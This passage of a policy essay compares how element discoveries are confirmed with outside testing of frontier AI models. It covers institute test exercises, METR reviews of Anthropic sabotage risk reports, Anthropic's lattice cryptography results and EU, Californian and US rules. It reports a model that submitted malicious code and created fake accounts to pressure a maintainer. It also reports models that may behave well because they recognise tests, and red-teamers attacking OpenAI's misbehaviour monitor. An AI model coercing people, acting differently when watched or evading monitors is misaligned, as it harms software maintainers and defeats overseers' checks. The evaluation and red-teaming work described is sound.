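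Two weeks later the same thing happened with new models from both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model. American tests could replace British ones as a check on the developer, but outsiders would need to know what the testers did. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the US government had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

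### When AISI and Anthropic studied the same failure

During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI (2026) called the episode a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

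AISI and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour independently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested.

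The disagreement matters for any rule that relies on a second laboratory to confirm a result. If a model behaves well because it recognises a scenario as a test, every laboratory that runs that scenario will get the same reassuring result. GSI and RIKEN ran a similar risk when they relied on Berkeley's beam energy in their searches for element 118. A second AI laboratory would need a scenario that the model could not recognise as a test, or evidence of whether the model had recognised it.

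### Three institutes run the same tests

Institutes from several countries have also tried running identical tests on one model, working through a network founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members now include nine countries and the European Union, according to AISI (2026).

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta whose weights are public, so they needed no special access. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to learn about the process of testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

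| Institute | GSM8K, school mathematics | SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points, or about 86 answers on the standard set of 1,319 problems.

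To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. Part of the cause was how their programs extracted a final answer from the model's text. The rest came from limits on reasoning length, which can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. After the corrections, the results from Singapore and the United States were 0.2 points apart.

The British and American results still differed by 1.6 points. If the reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points are standard errors, this is about twice the standard error of the difference. The difference is probably more statistically significant than that suggests, because both teams used the same problems, so it can't be due to one team having an easier set. It is still small for most purposes.

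The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points, but this time the institutes had deliberately varied their methods. They followed the same broad plan but wrote their own prompts, and the American team spent extra time improving its prompt for this test. If the warning threshold had been 80%, like OpenAI's for its biology quiz, only the American team would have issued a warning, even though all three teams tested the same model competently.

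Encouragingly, engineers in the exercise could find and fix the causes of a discrepancy of several points within weeks, provided they could see each other's code and logs. If each institute had published only its score, they might have argued about the model instead. The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results. Neither step would settle how hard a tester should work on elicitation, which depends partly on what the test is for.

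### From school mathematics to hacking

The later exercises were larger and did not include the American institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which examined how well models' safeguards worked in different languages. The third, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results.

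For the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two openly available models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. The models had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into systems or solving security puzzles. The Intercode test had 79 tasks, and the harder Cybench test had 40. The institutes first ran both tests with shared settings, which were ten attempts per task, the same tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed different settings to see what affected the score.

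Seah and colleagues combine the results of the common runs and do not give each laboratory's score, so readers cannot tell how closely the three laboratories agreed on a hacking test. The 2024 exercise therefore remains the clearest comparison between laboratories, although it used tests that good models had nearly mastered. The 2025 exercise provides mainly indirect evidence by showing which differences between laboratories would matter.

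The choice of test affected the results most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, so two institutes could form opposite impressions of the same model's hacking ability by choosing different public tests. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.

Chance also strongly affected results on individual tasks. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. With one prompt, its overall score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points from one attempt to the next. If two institutes had each run the tasks once with that prompt, their scores would have differed by eight points or more about 30% of the time, even with identical equipment. Running every task several times reduces this variation. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts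 brought most of the benefit and ten added little more.

Repeating the tests could not fix faults in the tests themselves. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, both models failed all ten attempts. The transcripts showed a failed download from the internet, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its actual name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

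Most of these faults make a model look weaker than it is, as the mistake in Singapore's first mathematics score did. The head start on Zero Energy is an exception. So when a second laboratory gets a lower score than the developer, poor elicitation or a broken test is usually a better first guess than exaggeration by the developer. The safety risk is that the developer makes such a mistake itself and nobody with better equipment repeats the test.

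The settings that worked in 2025 may not suit stronger models. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gave Model E almost no extra successes on Cybench. It had reached the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. AISI's warning a year later about tests with low token limits suggests that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so institutes would have to choose the limit again for each generation.

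Joint authorship did not prevent every mistake in the report either. Its main analysis shows Model E performing worse as temperature, the setting that controls randomness, increases, while Model F is largely unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models.

### Disagreements between graders

The other part of the 2025 exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes elsewhere translated the tasks and graded the agents' behaviour in English and eight other languages. This mostly checked the grading, since the other institutes were judging Singapore's runs.

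The agents behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks for one model, depending on the language, and in 14% to 35% for the other. Each figure came from a single run of 156 tasks. Seah and colleagues also had two other models grade the same behaviour. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The grading models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, an agent began carrying out a harmful request, then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted that as a failure, but some of the grading models passed it.

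The human graders sometimes disagreed. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders forced a verdict on unclear cases, while others marked them as impossible to judge. The report also gives two figures for one model's score in English, 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French one.

A low rate of harmful behaviour could also result from a model's lack of ability. One model seemed harder to trick into leaking information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the model's difficulty in using the translated tools and expected it to become less safe in Farsi as it became more capable. An institute that recorded only passes and failures would have mistaken this difficulty for caution.

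The institutes have continued this work in smaller groups. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak data during ordinary tasks, when nobody is trying to trick them, because agents had difficulty avoiding such leaks in the earlier exercise. In July, the network also issued best-practice guidance that includes instructions for tracking results and debugging a test (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance would help a second team repeat a test if the first team had kept records.

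### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They accessed the models through ordinary developer interfaces, and each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards to allow the tests. They published the results in August.

The companies reached the same main conclusion. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. General chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI had an interest in hiding a weakness in its own product, so its agreement makes the finding more credible.

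Both companies warned that artificial scenarios may not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI also said it was not attempting exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. A company's models may also do better on its own tests than a rival's equally safe models, because the company uses those tests to find and correct its models' faults.

The exchange mainly tested alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. It did not test a claim that a model was below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and it could not affect the release of models that were already public. The companies do not appear to have published a second round.

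Rival element laboratories had stronger reasons to check each other. Berkeley and Dubna competed for credit for discovering elements 104 and 105 and for the right to name them. The rivalry was unpleasant, but it led both laboratories to look for errors that friendlier colleagues might have missed.

An AI company can also gain from a competitor's embarrassment, since customers may move to a model that seems safer. But it gains little by spending weeks and a large computing budget to confirm that a competitor's model is harmless, and no scientific union will credit it with a discovery for doing so. If two companies test each other's models, each knows that the other will soon publish its findings, which may encourage both to be lenient.

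Access is also harder to arrange, because a serious test of dangerous capabilities needs an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and few developers would want to give that to a competitor. Still, the two companies carried out a version of the mutual checks that the experts appointed in 1974 never arranged between Berkeley and Dubna.

A government institute is a more natural recipient of that kind of access than a rival company because it has no competing model to sell. Rivalry still affects government institutes, though. The White House's request put American testers ahead of British ones for reasons unrelated to how well each institute found errors.

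## Outside experts who review a developer's own evidence

The element panels judged evidence that other people had produced. Their closest counterpart in AI is an outside expert who reads a developer's own evidence and publishes an opinion on it.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

A system card mostly gives test results. In a risk report, Anthropic uses such results and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has repeatedly shared these reports with METR, the evaluation organisation that also assessed Mythos 5.1, so that METR could review the argument.

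The 2025 pilot report concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. METR thought Anthropic had good reasons for withholding that material. Anthropic and METR both revised what they had written.

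In February 2026, METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews on 12 March, with appendices explaining how they differed. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the revised version, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions.

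METR's clearest disagreement came in May. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a section on the risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low in every field. METR examined the section using unpublished material, including five redacted passages. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR published this review together with an earlier version. In the later one, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make and still found the argument inadequate.

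This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. The element panel similarly praised Dubna's work on element 114 in 2003 but declined to accept the claim. That decision delayed recognition of the element by eight years, but METR's refusal delayed nothing because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 in February. By April, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the argument did not cover.

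The next reviews also came late. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published its opinions on two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. By then, Anthropic had published system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Reviews this late can improve the next report but can't inform the decision to release a model.

If a developer can veto a review, the public will see only the criticism that the developer tolerates. Some of METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The agreements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, gave those companies no right to approve publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but added that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." Whatever the terms of its work on Anthropic's reports, METR was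 at least able to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

METR's access to other developers has varied with the task. When it investigated the conduct of OpenAI's agents in August 2026, it again depended on access to records that OpenAI held. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. Because they were testing the system rather than reviewing evidence about it, they probably found some weaknesses that people who only read a description of it would have missed.

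### Claude's attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026 Anthropic gave outside experts a different kind of evidence. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way to attack lattice cryptography, which underlies two US encryption standards, and had written proofs of its results.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the point nearest to a given position seems to be extremely hard in so many dimensions. Cryptographers use such problems to build encryption that should resist future quantum computers. The US standards ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, use structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the structure makes encryption more efficient and that the most practical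 attacks make essentially no use of it.

Claude's algorithm exploits the structure. It requires a large quantum computer, and its running time is roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial.

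The formula is not enough to determine whether the attack is practical. For a fixed k, the running time is 2 to the power c × (log₂ n)², where c is a constant. Both standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the attack takes about 2 to the power 64c operations. That would be 2⁶⁴ operations if c were 1, which large conventional computers can manage, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, which no machine could ever carry out.

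A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) worked out that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack "galactic" and notes that it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. It adds that the attack gains its advantage as n grows, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by raising k and leaving n at 256.

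### How the panel formed and what it decided

Anthropic shared the results with several of the panel's eventual members on 16 November, and the panel published its assessment two weeks later, on 30 November, the same day as the papers. The fastest ruling on a new element took two years from the formation of the panel that made it.

The panel became public only in the last days of that fortnight. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced it and insisted that it was independent of the company. The panel's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. CIRG lists 21 members from universities and industry, who serve in a personal capacity.

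The outside experts were well qualified, but not all of them were neutral. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, for example, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He would probably have been ruled out under the unions' rules for element panels, which exclude anyone whose institution has a stake in a disputed claim. This matters less because his interest runs against Anthropic's, since a company gains attention from a dramatic attack and a designer would like the standards to survive. It would still have been better to include some members with no stake either way.

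Confidentiality was a problem here, as it had been for IUPAC, which rushed its 2015 announcement partly to prevent leaks. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers Anthropic briefed, posted a coded fingerprint of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having two AI models guess it.

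The panel recommended continuing the move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, since existing systems could be broken by far smaller quantum machines than the new attack requires. It advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but left open whether their improvements would make the standards easier to break. Nobody knows how far c in the simplified formula can fall. Anthropic was more confident. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company ran its own tests and ruled out any practical danger from the attack.

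The panel's caution seems better justified. Anthropic tested the improvements that its staff and models had thought of, but human experts had not thought of the attack itself.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition and called for a fresh look at some of the field's projections. Two days earlier, Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, had predicted that it would take weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards. NIST's statement is good guidance on whether to keep using ML-KEM today, but it carries less weight as a judgement of ML-KEM's long-term security because it came quickly and from the body that chose the standard.

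### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Anthropic published its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A successful check shows that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. A careless author might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

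A true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper is easier to overlook. OpenAI supplied Lean code for about 290 of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October 2026. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would have been mistaken.

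When Martin (2026) described the release in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, only AI models had compared the lattice papers' formal statements with the written ones. Outsiders can make this comparison themselves without access to Claude, and the Xena post describes it as usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean.

Checking a proof can still require help from the developer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and they refused to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone else with a machine that size could have run the same check.

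### Why a missing ability is harder to check

Readers could still check the lattice proofs if Anthropic deleted the model that wrote them, and testers could still run a working exploit against the faulty software. These checks would confirm that the theorem is true or that the exploit works, but they would not show how much guidance people gave the model, how many attempts failed or how much computing it used. Anthropic did the cryptography research partly to find out what its systems could do, and readers still need the company's records to confirm that part of the result.

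A developer cannot prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the claim covers every prompt, tool and computing budget that someone might use, and the developer has tried only some of them. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6, but if weak elicitation had made the model look less capable than it was, the documents it reviewed would have contained the same error.

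The cryptographers faced this difficulty too. Anthropic told them that it had found no better way for conventional computers to attack mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG reported this as something "Anthropic said", and could do little more because it had no access to the failed searches. It treated Anthropic's account, together with the three papers that strengthen the theory of unstructured lattices, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. In Martin's article, published within a day, the panel itself "found no quantum improvement", although the unsuccessful search was Anthropic's.

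CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These details would make failures more informative, just as Berkeley's beam dose let others calculate what its search for element 112 could have missed. If a model fails in all of 300 independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% chance would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 300. That limit applies only to the prompts and tools used in those attempts, and the model might succeed at once with better ones.

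### The reviewers compared with an element panel

IUPAC and IUPAP appoint the panel that judges claims to new elements, and the laboratories making those claims have no say in its membership. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, and CIRG's members saw the lattice results early, because the developer chose to share them. Reviewers who depend on a developer for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it, although METR's criticism in May suggests that the effect is not overwhelming.

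Reviewers who would like a claim to be false can be more convincing than neutral ones when they accept it. Before the lattice results, researchers at Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026. They had weeks to look for a mistake, and withdrew their scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. When a developer claims that its model is harmless, the equivalent reviewer would be a determined critic with full access to the model, and developers have little reason to invite one.

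An element panel now has a right to further information, which may include raw data, whereas METR has had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic has cooperated considerably, and METR has read unredacted arguments and internal reviews. But a risk report is a summary, and its readers can easily miss a fault in records they don't know about. The cryptographers needed raw data less to judge the attack, because the proof was the evidence.

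The public also has to be able to check the reviewers. K. H. Schmidt cast doubt on Berkeley's element 118 using only the published decay times, and Ryan reached much the same conclusion as CIRG one day after Anthropic released its papers. Outsiders can't do this with the passages that Anthropic showed only to METR. Some of those redactions may be necessary, because explaining how a company detects sabotage could help someone evade detection.

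Mathematical results can also be secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic made these discoveries, which are separate from the lattice papers. There may be good reasons to keep them private until organisations have replaced the affected systems. Until then, outsiders must trust the government's assessment, even if the results would be easy to check.

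## Laws and commitments on outside evaluation

Anthropic decided what to show METR and the cryptographers, and when. By December 2026, developers had less choice under some rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires outside tests of the most advanced models. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose whether outsiders took part in their risk assessments. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors. None of these rules or promises requires anyone to confirm a particular result.

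### When the EU Code requires an outside test

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code sets out one way to meet these duties, and signing it is voluntary. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the European Commission, expects developers that have not signed to comply in some other way.

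Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that has signed must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, and again if its reasons for thinking those risks acceptable no longer hold. It must usually renew its assessment of its most capable models every six months. Qualified outsiders must run evaluations as part of this process, in addition to the developer's own. A review of documents, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, would probably not meet this requirement.

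Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different route to harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question, although the developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.

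A reference model is like a known descendant in a decay chain, except that other experiments must already have securely identified the descendant, while the Code does not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A model released before the Code appeared can be a reference model if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model can be one once the developer has finished assessing it and reported to the AI Office. A developer could apparently use one exempt model to exempt the next, and small increases in risk could add up.

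The other exception lets a developer release a model without outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The TWG would not have waived confirmation just because it was difficult, but under the Code a shortage of evaluators can be enough, because the developer itself decides how much the missing evaluation matters.

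### What evaluators are entitled to

Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version would let them avoid the filters that send risky requests from Claude Fable to an older model. The developer must also provide relevant information, such as past test results, and enough computing power to repeat runs. It must support the engineering work of finding bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

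The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate testing period for most risks and methods. METR had ten with Claude Mythos 5.1. If a developer waited until its model was ready to open a 20-business-day call for evaluators, then allowed another 20 for testing, it would need eight weeks. Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so a developer working at that pace needs to find its evaluators before its model is ready.

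Developers need the evaluators' permission to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies. This helps keep private test questions out of the next model's training data.

The Code also requires the developer to support testing after release, unless the model is exempt as similarly safe. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A second team could use this access to try to reproduce a published result, but the developer writes the criteria for choosing among applicants, and the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators.

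### Why the Code stops short of confirmation

An outside evaluator can meet the Code's requirements without repeating any of the developer's tests or trying to overturn its conclusion. The evaluator might use a different set of hacking tasks, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and never examine the developer's score.

The Code comes closest to independent confirmation in its requirement that evaluations be reproducible. A developer can show reproducibility by having an independent party reproduce the result, by giving the AI Office enough of its data and code, or by using publicly available tools. The last two options make it possible for someone to repeat the test without requiring anyone to do so.

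The developer's report to the AI Office must include all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how the developer carried out elicitation and scoring, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more.

Five samples would expose a common fault but could easily miss a rarer one. In the international hacking exercise of 2025, 40% of one model's failed attempts on one test and 13% of another's showed signs of technical problems. Five random failures would include at least one such attempt about 92% of the time for the first model, but only about half the time for the second. The chances would be lower if some of the samples were successful attempts.

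### How the EU can enforce its rules

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked what the Commission could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

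The Office may lack the staff to check many results itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is between two and seven people per company, if the Code's drafters were right about the number of companies. The drafters had wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### California's disclosure rule

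California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to describe any third-party involvement. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says the developer must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". A developer that used none can therefore comply by saying so.

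ZwillGen, also a law firm, notes that a system card can fulfil these duties. For companies that already published detailed cards, the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

An earlier version of the bill included amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The 2030 date was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether developers were following their own safety protocols. In this form of review, an auditor could have approved a developer that ran every promised test but got a wrong answer.

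The final law left out the audits. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give its intent as "to create more transparency". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objected that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for test results. An official can see from a system card that no outsider was involved, but not that weak elicitation made a score too low.

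### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

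This is mainly a promise of review. An auditor could examine how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and might run some tests, but doesn't have to repeat the company's evaluations or agree with its conclusion that a model is below a threshold.

The Accord itself had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to some in December:

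| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene the board committee |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before their standards are due, even though the auditors would presumably apply those standards. The standards are internal, so two companies could pass their audits against different ones. The audits themselves have no deadline.

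The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called them "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they were only "a start". The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but creates none.

### Three bills and the idea of evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of these bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

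The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If developers kept releasing models at the 2026 pace, they would replace their current models several times before then.

The AI Office is considering a related idea called "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The evaluators would not necessarily work for a government. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027.

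Evaluators inside a company could see failed runs and abandoned tests, whereas the cryptographers had to take Anthropic's word for its unsuccessful searches. But evaluators who use the company's own tools may share its mistakes. They may also grow close to the people whose work they are judging, and the AI Office has raised the possibility of rotating evaluators or imposing cooling-off periods.

### Who settles a disagreement

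Under the EU Code, the developer appoints the outside evaluators and provides their access and computing budget, unlike in the unions' procedure for new elements. The Code does not specify who pays the evaluators' fees. It requires them to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but does not specify how much paid work an evaluator can accept before it becomes dependent.

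The AI Office is working on how to decide who qualifies as an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

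| Rule | What it requires | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | An outside test, with two exceptions | The developer | The AI Office, using its powers under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Disclosure | The developer, if it wants one | No body has the task of judging disputed results |
| White House Accord | Review of controls | The developer | The developer's own board |
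| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The government | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

If a developer concludes that its new model is below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability but an outside evaluator finds that it is above, the developer still decides under the EU Code whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify its decision to the AI Office, explain whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced it, and include the evaluator's report as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If an agreement prevents the developer from including the report, it must still include the relevant results.

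The Office should have all this by the day of release. But it can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must explain the developer's decision but need not include the evaluator's report, so the Office might first read that report three weeks after the public got access to the model.

The Office could then demand more evidence, test the model and order the developer to act. The Commission may also appoint its own independent experts, whom another Commission notice distinguishes from the evaluators that developers use to comply with the Code. These powers make the Office the closest existing counterpart to a JWP, but more powerful, since a JWP could only withhold recognition.

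A JWP had to decide whether the evidence established a new element, and it published its reasons, so critics such as Marinov could answer them point by point. The AI Office, however, decides whether a developer has complied and whether a risk requires action, so it could order stronger safeguards as a precaution without deciding whose test was right. The Code also does not automatically refer disagreements to the Office or set a deadline for resolving them.

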